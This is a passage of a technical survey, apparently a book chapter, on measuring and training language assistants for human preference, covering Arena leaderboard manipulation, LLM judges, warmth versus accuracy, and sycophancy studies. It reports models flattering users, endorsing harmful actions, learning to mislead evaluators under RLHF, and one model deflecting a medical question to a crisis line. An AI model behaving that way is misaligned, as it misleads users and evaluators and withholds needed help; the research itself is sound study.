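| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

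First and tenth place are 26 points apart, so the formula predicts that the top model would win only about 54% of decisive votes against the tenth. The first four models would share first place under Chiang and colleagues' rule.

The general leaderboard also ranks models differently from Arena's tests of practical work. Claude Fable 5.2 led the agent leaderboard by a wide margin and came first in web development, but tied with the older Claude Opus 4.6 in general chat. IT之家 cautions that the votes reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

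Margins of error shrink about as fast as theory predicts as votes accumulate. In early August, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 at 1509 ± 6 on 17,799 votes. By November, the model's score was 1504 ± 4 on 45,315 votes, an increase that should shrink a margin of 6 to about 3.8.

A model's narrow lead can depend on very few votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that removing five carefully chosen votes from 57,477 on Arena changed the top model, as did reversing three. Changing the order by enough that the margins of error no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes, on average across the paper's datasets. Random changes barely affected the overall ranking, so the results raise more concern about manipulation than about ordinary noise.

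### Llama 4 and private testing

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. This puzzled users, who found it weaker than some models ranked below it. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely explanation was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get.

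In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version to the site and announced that it would update its rules. The score belonged to a model that people couldn't download, though a developer may have good reasons to train a model for conversation.

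Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that the entry was part of a wider practice. Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names and publish only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they say their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

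Testing many versions can raise the best score even if all are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. To demonstrate this, the team entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, around 20 points each, overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who keeps only the highest score exploits that noise.

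Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about how much developers gain by picking the best of many versions. They simulated the practice, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

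Luck alone could plausibly produce Arena's figure. The margins in the November 2026 table imply a standard error of about 6 points at 3,000 votes, and the luckiest of 50 equal models would score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or roughly 14 points. But if voters like some versions more than others, the advantage of picking the best one doesn't disappear with new votes. Arena regards this selection as helping developers find their best model. It is also a form of training on Arena's voters, and it favors developers who can test more versions.

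In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison complains that Arena avoided this point in its first response. He asks Arena to publish the number of versions tested and all their scores, which would let readers judge how much selection contributed to a top ranking.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while those from the start-up Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for visitors. Weighting can correct the ratings for uneven sampling, but developers whose models appear more often still get more of the prompts, which they can use in training.

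To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the copies' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. The two copies trained on Arena data scored slightly lower on the MMLU knowledge test than the copy trained without it. Arena points out that a language model, not people, judged the replies to the Arena prompts. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena-like prompts without becoming more knowledgeable, but not how many points it would gain from human voters.

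Arena's rules address some of these problems. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires that a model listed before its release be identical to the version the developer later makes public. Arena marks scores based on private tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and it keeps a public list of retired models. But developers can still test several versions privately, and Arena still shares conversation data with them.

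### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters may also favour a reply for its length or its bullet points. Arena's correction, called style control, adds these features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A-s_B+\sum_k w_k(x_{kA}-x_{kB})\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' ratings, $x_k$ is a feature such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases, and $w_k$ is how much voters favour that feature. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability, as before. Fitting the ratings and weights together estimates how the models would compare if their replies had the same length and formatting.

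The correction can be large compared with the gaps between the top-ranked models. Fradkin and colleagues estimated how often longer replies win. By their estimate, a model whose replies were always one standard deviation longer than those of equally accurate rivals would gain about 70 points, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

However, when a longer reply wins because it is more useful, the correction discounts part of what made it better. It also fails to adjust for anything the formula doesn't measure, such as flattery. A developer should compare the raw and corrected results, and read the replies if the two differ a lot.

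### Voters who become harder to please

Ratings can also fall because the people giving them have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs in which both models had a fixed version, so any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs appeared often in both years, and the share rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. (It had fallen in the first months of the study, when there were few votes.)

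Both results make sense if a voter rejects any reply below a certain standard. Suppose a voter thinks one reply deserves 6 out of 10 and the other 5. With a standard of 4, the voter picks the better reply. If the standard rises to 7, the voter marks both as bad but still thinks the first is better.

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise. It remained when they controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and it also appeared in periods when the site's design didn't change. Different people joining didn't fully explain it, because the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. The later newcomers arrived, the harsher they were from their first recorded vote. Seeing an especially strong model in the previous comparison did not make the next verdict harsher, which suggests the change was gradual.

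The researchers attribute this to people expecting more as AI improves. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes was about the same in August 2024 as in May 2023, although a typical model from the later month would have been expected to score 78% against one from the earlier month. But the records don't show which other AI systems people had used, or whether people had higher standards or were reading more closely. Voter identifiers are also based on network addresses, so some may cover several people.

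A fall in thumbs-up ratings over six months therefore doesn't prove that the assistant got worse. The simplest safeguard is for developers to keep the old version unchanged and compare it with the new one side by side, in the same week and with the same judges.

A developer who needs an absolute measure can correct for changes in users' standards by tracking how they rate models that stay the same. Suppose users reject 15% of an assistant's replies in January and 22% in July, while rejections of an unchanged reference model rise from 18% to 24%. Stricter users probably account for six of the assistant's seven extra percentage points, and the other one may be a real decline. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly shift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise for each model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

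The unadjusted figure still matters, because users who reject 22% of replies are dissatisfied whatever the reason. A side-by-side comparison alone would not show this, since a new version can win 60% of the time against an old one even when neither is good enough.

### Representative panels and several qualities

Arena's voters choose to take part and give one overall verdict. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tried to improve on both points with a test named HUMAINE. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, balanced by age, ethnicity and politics, and adjusted the results to match census data. The researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants.

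Each person chose a topic and talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns. They then chose the better model, or a tie, on five questions: reasoning and task performance; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; trust, ethics and safety; and the overall winner.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. The other models' ranks depended more on whom the researchers asked. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

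Rankings also varied by question. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second for reasoning and task performance but eighth for communication style. A companion app developer who looked only at the overall winner would miss this difference.

People called only 10% of comparisons a tie overall, but 65% on trust, ethics and safety. To handle ties, Petrova and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad p_{\text{tie}} = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad p_B = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu$$

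Here $\eta$ is A's advantage over B, and $\nu$ is how readily people call a tie on that question. For two equal models, $\nu = 0.22$ gives 10% ties and $\nu = 3.7$ gives 65%. At the higher tie rate, getting the same number of decisive votes takes about 2.6 times as many comparisons.

A tie on safety may mean that both models were safe, or that the conversation did not test their safety. The second explanation probably accounts for many of the ties, because people mostly asked for information and only 10.5% of conversations were about personal advice. Petrova and colleagues recommend separate tests with sensitive topics or high-stakes questions. They also acknowledge that their five questions may miss humour and empathy, which people often want in a social dialogue system.

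Sending each message to both models keeps the comparison fair, but it makes the conversation less natural. If one model asks whether anything happened with Sam and the other offers a draft message, the user has to write a single reply that suits both. To see how each conversation would develop on its own, a developer can instead randomly assign each person to one model and compare the two groups' ratings. This needs more participants, because nobody sees both models.

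### Language models as judges

Human panels are also slow and expensive. HUMAINE paid participants £9 an hour for sessions of about 15 minutes, or roughly £2.25 per comparison. Developers therefore often ask a language model to choose between replies.

Model judges can produce rankings close to those from people. In their training experiment, Singh and colleagues used ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts for which a language model judges the replies. They cite a 98.6% correlation between its rankings and Arena's human rankings. Agreement on individual replies is harder to achieve, especially in emotional conversations like those in the AttuneBench study.

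A judge that often disagrees with people on individual cases can still identify the version they prefer overall, because random errors average out. Suppose people prefer the new version in 60% of cases, and a judge matches their choice 65% of the time, with errors that favour neither version. The judge will then prefer the new version in 53% of cases ($0.6 \times 0.65 + 0.4 \times 0.35$). That lead could easily be chance with 500 prompts but would be clear with 5,000, and extra verdicts from a model are cheap.

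Extra verdicts don't help if the judge has a consistent bias. Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, list several that earlier studies found, including a preference for longer replies, overly generous scores and sensitivity to which reply comes first. Asking about each pair twice, in both orders, exposes the last of these. For the others, Polo and colleagues compare the judge with a small set of human verdicts, using a model of the form

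$$\text{judge's score} = \beta \times \text{people's score} + \gamma \times \text{features of the reply}$$

If $\gamma$ for length is positive, the judge gives more credit for length than people do, and the developer can subtract the difference. In tests with six judges, the corrected scores agreed better with human ratings.

The correction should remove only the part of the judge's preference for longer replies that people don't share. People also like longer replies to some extent, so a judge that ignored length completely could match their choices less closely. The correction can also become outdated. If the next version of the assistant uses a new kind of flattery that sways the judge's verdicts, verdicts on older replies won't reveal it, so the developer needs some new human judgements for each version.

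## Keeping answers accurate while training for preference

People may prefer a new version of an assistant even if it gets more facts wrong. Suppose a user writes, "I'm so worried about my dad. If he has a heart attack, he should cough hard until it stops, right?" Coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, and the father would need an ambulance. A newly trained assistant might get this wrong because it has lost the ability to answer correctly, in which case it would also fail a plain question about coughing and heart attacks. Or it might still answer the plain question correctly but agree with this user, who is frightened and seems to want a yes.

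A standard benchmark detects only lost ability, because it asks every question neutrally, with no sign that the user is worried or hoping for a particular answer. A model that has kept its knowledge will score as well as before, even if it often agrees with upset users' mistakes. To find those errors, a developer has to ask the same question twice, once plainly and once as a worried user would put it. If only the second answer is wrong, the model had the knowledge but didn't use it.

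### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, the loss of ability that InstructGPT showed on reading and translation, varies a lot between models. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, used DPO to train two models on people's preferences for harmless replies. The average score across five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, code and mathematics fell by 5.42 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.49 for Qwen2.5 7B.

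The researchers also asked which preference judgements do the damage. One warning sign is a pair in which the reference model already finds one reply much more likely than the other, measured by

$$\Delta p = \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are again the chosen and rejected replies, and $|y|$ is a reply's length. If $\Delta p$ is far above zero, the model already favours the chosen reply and has little to learn from the pair. If it is far below zero, the model has to change a great deal to fit the pair. Training on the riskiest fifth of pairs by this measure cost Llama 3.48 points, while training on the safest fifth cost 0.08. Pairs of very unequal length also did more damage.

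The table compares Llama after training on all the pairs, on a random 5%, and on the 5% that looked safest and most useful. The last column shows the rise in the share of unseen pairs where the model gives the preferred reply a higher probability than the other one.

| Training pairs | Benchmark points lost | Gain on unseen preferences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
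| Selected 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Most of the reduction in the alignment tax came from training on fewer pairs. Careful selection mainly helped Llama learn the preferences better. For Qwen, it also lowered the tax to 0.13 points, compared with 0.70 for a random sample.

Preference-based training can also raise benchmark scores. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained reasoning models with a reward model and left out all prompts about mathematics and competitive programming. Scores on a programming test, LiveCodeBench v6, still rose by 9 to 11 points. The researchers say the training helped by making the models' reasoning shorter and less repetitive, partly because reasoning that hit the length limit tended to earn a low reward. If so, the models probably became better at using an ability they already had.

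The same training lowered scores by 12 to 21 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit. One model fell from 70.8 to 50.1, then reached 90.2 after later stages that included practice on exact instructions. A developer therefore needs to check each ability separately, and a loss partway through training may not be permanent.

A lower score can also come from a change in style. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained Qwen3.8-27B to write shorter and less formal Korean. The median reply length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. On investment questions, the share of required warnings the model gave unprompted, such as the risk of losing capital, fell by about 22 percentage points. But when Han told the original and retrained models how long to make their replies, the gap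 shrank to 3–5 points at 400 characters or more and disappeared at 200 or fewer. The retrained model could still give the warnings, but its short replies left them out.

These figures need some caution, because Han could not confirm afterwards which version had produced each set of replies, and the two automatic detectors of warnings often disagreed. The method is still useful, because a developer can ask the old version for replies as short as the new one's before concluding that the new one has forgotten something. An investor still misses the warning, whether the model has forgotten it or left it out of a shorter reply.

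### Warm models and wrong answers

The best-known evidence that changing a model's manner can reduce its accuracy comes from a University of Oxford study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, which covered factual, technical and creative requests as well as advice. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, to imitate the rewritten replies.

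The original and warm models answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with human grades. On plain questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals on average. The increase was smallest for trivia, at 4.9 points, and largest for medicine, at 8.6.

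The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), quotes some of the replies. Asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, an original model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm version replied that it was important to acknowledge "lots of differing opinions". On the coughing question, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

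The researchers also extended each question with a sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model or how much was at stake. In other versions they added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user adds | Extra errors from warm models (percentage points) |
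|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Deference to the model | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. In the analysis of wrong beliefs, the gap was already 6.8 points on plain questions, so only about four of the 11 points came from the user stating a wrong belief.

Scores on MMLU and on a test of school mathematics barely changed, except that Llama 8B, the smallest model, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only those two tests would have seen nothing wrong with the other four models. The trivia and medical questions would have revealed part of the problem even without emotional context, so the choice of benchmark matters too. Ibrahim and colleagues don't know why warmth affected some tests and not others.

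The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. To check whether any change of style would have the same effect, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. An earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), ran this check on only two models.

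Both versions of the paper also say that error rates rose by "10 to 30 percentage points". The average rise was below 9 points on each of the four tests, so this can't be the average effect. It presumably describes the worst combinations of model, question and user message. The press release changes the figure to "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which has a different meaning. If a model gets 10% of answers wrong, a rise of 30 percentage points takes it to 40%, while 30% more mistakes takes it to 13%. In relative terms, errors rose by an average of 60% across the tests.

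### Whether warmth was the cause

The study trained its models only to imitate examples, without using choices between replies, so it doesn't show that preference-based training for warmth would have the same effect. Its models date from 2024, and the researchers say commercial developers may train more carefully. They also warn that their tests may overstate the risk if people rarely share something personal when asking a factual question.

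In an October 2026 reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues question whether warmth was to blame. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of each model learned from warm rewrites and another from the original replies. The table shows the average loss on three of the Oxford team's tests, covering misconceptions, trivia and medicine.

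| Model | Points lost with original replies | Points lost with warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| Average | 6.3 | 5.9 |

Training without added warmth did about as much harm. Shi and colleagues think the cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

This seems to contradict the Oxford finding that cold training was harmless, but both results could be right. The Oxford team tried cold training only on larger models, and small models may lose ability with any retraining. A cold, direct style may also protect accuracy, which would bias the comparison with the warm models. Training a large model on the unedited conversations would help settle this. The reply also does not affect the finding about sadness, because the models in this table were not given emotional questions.

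Another of their experiments, closer to preference-based training, used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 7B with an AI judge that mainly rewarded empathy. The model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, and its mathematics score stayed the same. Its trivia score fell from 35% to 29%, and its score for sticking to what it believes under pressure fell from 26% to 20%. This was a single run on one small model, so it only weakly supports the Oxford result. None of these studies tests a leading assistant from 2026.

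### Combining correctness and liking in one reward

A developer can try to protect accuracy by rewarding it directly. Suppose each reply gets one score for correctness and another for how much people like it, and the reward is

$$R = \text{correctness} + w \times \text{liking}$$

Suppose a blunt, correct reply to the coughing question might score 1 for correctness and 0.2 for liking, while a pleasing, wrong one scores 0 and 0.9. If liking is weighted $w$ times as much as correctness, their rewards are $1 + 0.2w$ and $0.9w$. The wrong reply gets the higher reward when $0.7w > 1$, or when $w$ is more than about 1.43.

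That threshold assumes a perfect check. If the check passes 20% of wrong replies and fails 10% of correct ones, the average correctness scores become 0.2 and 0.9. The wrong reply then scores higher overall when $w$ exceeds 1. A developer who set $w$ at 1.2 to leave a safety margin would train the model to give the wrong answer.

A stricter design counts liking only if the reply passes the check. Wang and colleagues used one for exact instructions:

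$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\text{liking}) & \text{if the reply passes} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

Since $\sigma$ always lies between 0 and 1, every reply that passes the automatic check scores higher than every reply that fails, however high the failing reply's liking score is. The liking score is still needed, because when the team rewarded the automatic check alone, the models' scores on a test of human preference fell. A badly written summary received the full reward as long as it was under the word limit. With the combined reward, instruction-following improved substantially and the preference scores fell only slightly.

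This is encouraging, but a program can count words far more reliably than it can check facts. Like a benchmark, a fact check needs an answer key, which many conversations lack. The check also has to fail replies that avoid the question. A check for false statements alone would pass "There are lots of differing opinions about the moon landings", and the liking score would then reward that reply for sounding friendly.

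### Teaching replies that are warm and correct

The blunt reply loses because of its tone. A correct reply can also be warm: "It's frightening to think about. Coughing won't stop a heart attack, though, so if he ever has chest pain, call an ambulance straight away." If people rate their liking for it at 0.8, its reward is $1 + 0.8w$, and the pleasing, wrong reply beats it only when $w$ is above 10. The weights matter much less once the model writes replies like this one.

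A developer can teach a model both accuracy and warmth by training it to prefer a warm, correct reply over a warm, wrong one and over a blunt, correct one. The first comparison teaches accuracy, because both replies are equally warm, and the second teaches warmth. Pairs in which a warm, wrong reply is preferred to a blunt, correct one teach the model to put warmth ahead of accuracy. A developer can remove these pairs by fact-checking the replies.

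The nearest test of this idea measured safety, not factual accuracy. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote real conversations so that the users were blunt and disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm while calming things down. They then trained four small models to imitate the assistant. After this training, all four gave warmer replies and were less likely to help with harmful requests. When they rewrote only the users' messages, safety improved but warmth did not. Scores on MMLU fell modestly, so the method didn't remove the alignment tax.

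Shi and colleagues tried matching the tone to the task, using 4,803 examples that resembled their tests. One version of each model learned a warm tone for everything. Another learned to be direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and warm only in emotional conversations. Warmth everywhere lowered trivia scores by at most 3 points, but on a test of whether a model's answers stay consistent under pressure, the three models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. The training seems to have left the models' knowledge largely intact but made them less likely to state it. With the varied tone, scores on the pressure test changed by −8, +20 and −6 points. That test has only 125 questions, so the smaller changes may be noise, but all three models scored higher with the varied tone than with uniform warmth.

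Instructing a model to put accuracy first is easier, and *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of agreeable personas in 13 open models, recommends it. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, though some of the answers marked wrong may just have been worded more chattily, since marking required an exact match. Telling the model to be accurate first and warm second kept the score at 73.0% but achieved only about a sixth of the gain in empathy.

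### Asking factual questions in emotional conversations

Developers need a way to test whether their chosen remedy worked. Shi and colleagues built one such test, EMOFACT, from 1,664 ordinary test questions. They wrote sentences expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation and placed one before or after each question, giving eight emotional versions of each. The correct answer never changes, so any difference in the score comes from the emotion.

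Across six versions of two models, trivia scores fell by 1 to 5 points, while scores for honesty under pressure rose by at least 5. The largest drop was in medical reasoning, where the original Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43% to 29%. It sometimes sent the user to a crisis line instead of answering. A developer should count that reply as a failure, even though it is cautious and kind, because someone desperate about a parent's chest pain needs the medical answer.

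Using the same questions in both forms also makes the test more precise. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, a model gets 40 right when asked plainly but wrong when the user is sad, and 15 the other way round. The net loss is 25 questions, or 5 points, and the 95% margin of error is about

$$\frac{1.96\sqrt{40+15}}{500} \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

If the two conditions used different questions and the model were right about 80% of the time, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so the same loss could easily be due to chance.

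The developer should run the test on the old version as well as the new one. Llama's 14-point drop in medical reasoning appeared before anyone had trained it to be warm, so a developer who tested only a warm version might have blamed the drop on the warmth training.

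## Finding out when people approve of what harms them

Fact-checking an assistant's replies won't reveal every way they can harm someone. Suppose the user who is angry with their sister asks whether to send the harsh draft, and the assistant answers, "You have every right to be furious, and she needs to hear it." Nothing in that reply is clearly false. The user gives it a thumbs-up and sends the draft. A week later the siblings are no longer speaking, but the developer sees only the thumbs-up.

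This reply was sycophantic if the sister didn't deserve the message, but the assistant was right to agree if she did. To measure sycophancy, a developer therefore has to find out when agreement was unwarranted, rather than count how often an assistant agrees with people.

### How a taste for agreement enters training

Preference-based training can produce sycophancy in stages. Raters sometimes choose a reply because it agrees with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and optimisation then makes agreement more common. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested each stage with data and models from Anthropic.

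To see what raters reward, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers fitted a formula to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors. But people also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

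As with the warm and terse replies about Sam, optimisation can turn even a small preference into a strong tendency. If agreement wins 56% of comparisons between otherwise equal replies, optimisation at $\beta = 0.1$ would take a reference model from agreeing half the time to agreeing 92% of the time. When the user is wrong, the reward for truthfulness favours disagreement, and the result depends on whether that reward is larger than the reward for agreement.

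The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared sycophantic replies, which convincingly agreed with the user, with replies that corrected the misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

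Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so when they chose a sycophantic reply, it wasn't to hear that they were right. They probably missed the error because they weren't allowed to look anything up and the sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive. Using raters with time and sources might fix this, but adding more raters of the same kind would not.

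Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. When a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, the reply that the reward model picked was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A selector that always favoured truthful replies would have reduced this to about 25%. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, such as repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But picking the best of up to 32 replies from a model without the sycophantic instruction reduced this kind of sycophancy. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so preference judgements can't be its only source.

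Newer evidence suggests that raters are less to blame than this study implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether the agreement people preferred was appropriate. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a lead of 10.6 points. The lead was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. The lead was often largest where the user was right.

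The collections differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 points on Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Arena voters pick the reply they like for themselves, while Community Alignment was designed to study people's values, so how developers ask for judgements may matter as much as whom they ask. The researchers didn't train models on these data, so they could not show how much sycophancy training on each collection would produce.

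AI judges can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for 20 appealing values, including empathy and supportiveness. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on each guide and on a matching guide that favoured the opposite value. Models trained on the appealing values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. They had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

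*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) concludes that training on an imperfect reward taught models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answer was wrong. A fall in approval also doesn't always mean that a model has got worse. When the researchers trained a comparison model only on whether its answers were correct or its programs passed every test, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, people often marked themselves as unsure because the model's explanations were unconvincing.

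### Advice that takes the user's side

The most direct evidence that people like advice that may harm them comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. An AI judge labelled each reply, and the rate was

$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{E}{E+R}$$

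where $E$ is the number of replies that explicitly endorsed the action and $R$ is the number that explicitly did not.

The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which appears to mean 49 percentage points. A table in the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), covers 3,027 requests for personal advice. Among replies that took a clear side, people endorsed the user's action 39.1% of the time, and models did so about 87% of the time on average. The models therefore endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did, a gap of about 48 points.

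The formula leaves out replies that took no clear side, which were the majority for every model and for people. With those included, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user in 39% of replies, compared with 12% for people. Two small models endorsed users about as rarely as people did. Most models were still more approving than people, but the size of the gap depends heavily on whether replies that took no clear side are counted.

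A second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was at fault. The researchers chose only posts in which readers had blamed the writer, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. One writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

On its own, the 51% doesn't show whether the models favour users or are just bad at judging disputes, because they had to give a one-word verdict and a coin toss would have sided with the writer half the time. In the third test, on 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, endorsement averaged 47% and ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

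The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In the first two, people imagined they had written a post whose readers judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, on seven-point scales.

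| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Own dispute, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the approving replies more. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

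Warmth may make a model less accurate, but a warm, human-like tone did not change how much the AI's verdict affected people's judgement of the dispute. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. They didn't seem to notice the bias either. According to the preprint, 7% of people who had received approval spontaneously described the AI as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% of those who had received disapproval.

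These experiments compare approving replies with disapproving ones, and neither kind is ordinary balanced advice. In the live chat, the researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore arise because harsh criticism makes people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

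The live chat also used disputes in which either side might reasonably be right. Someone in the right has no need to apologise, so becoming surer of being right isn't clearly a harm. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because outside readers had blamed the writer, but the participants had nothing at stake. All three experiments measured intentions straight after the advice, not whether people later made amends.

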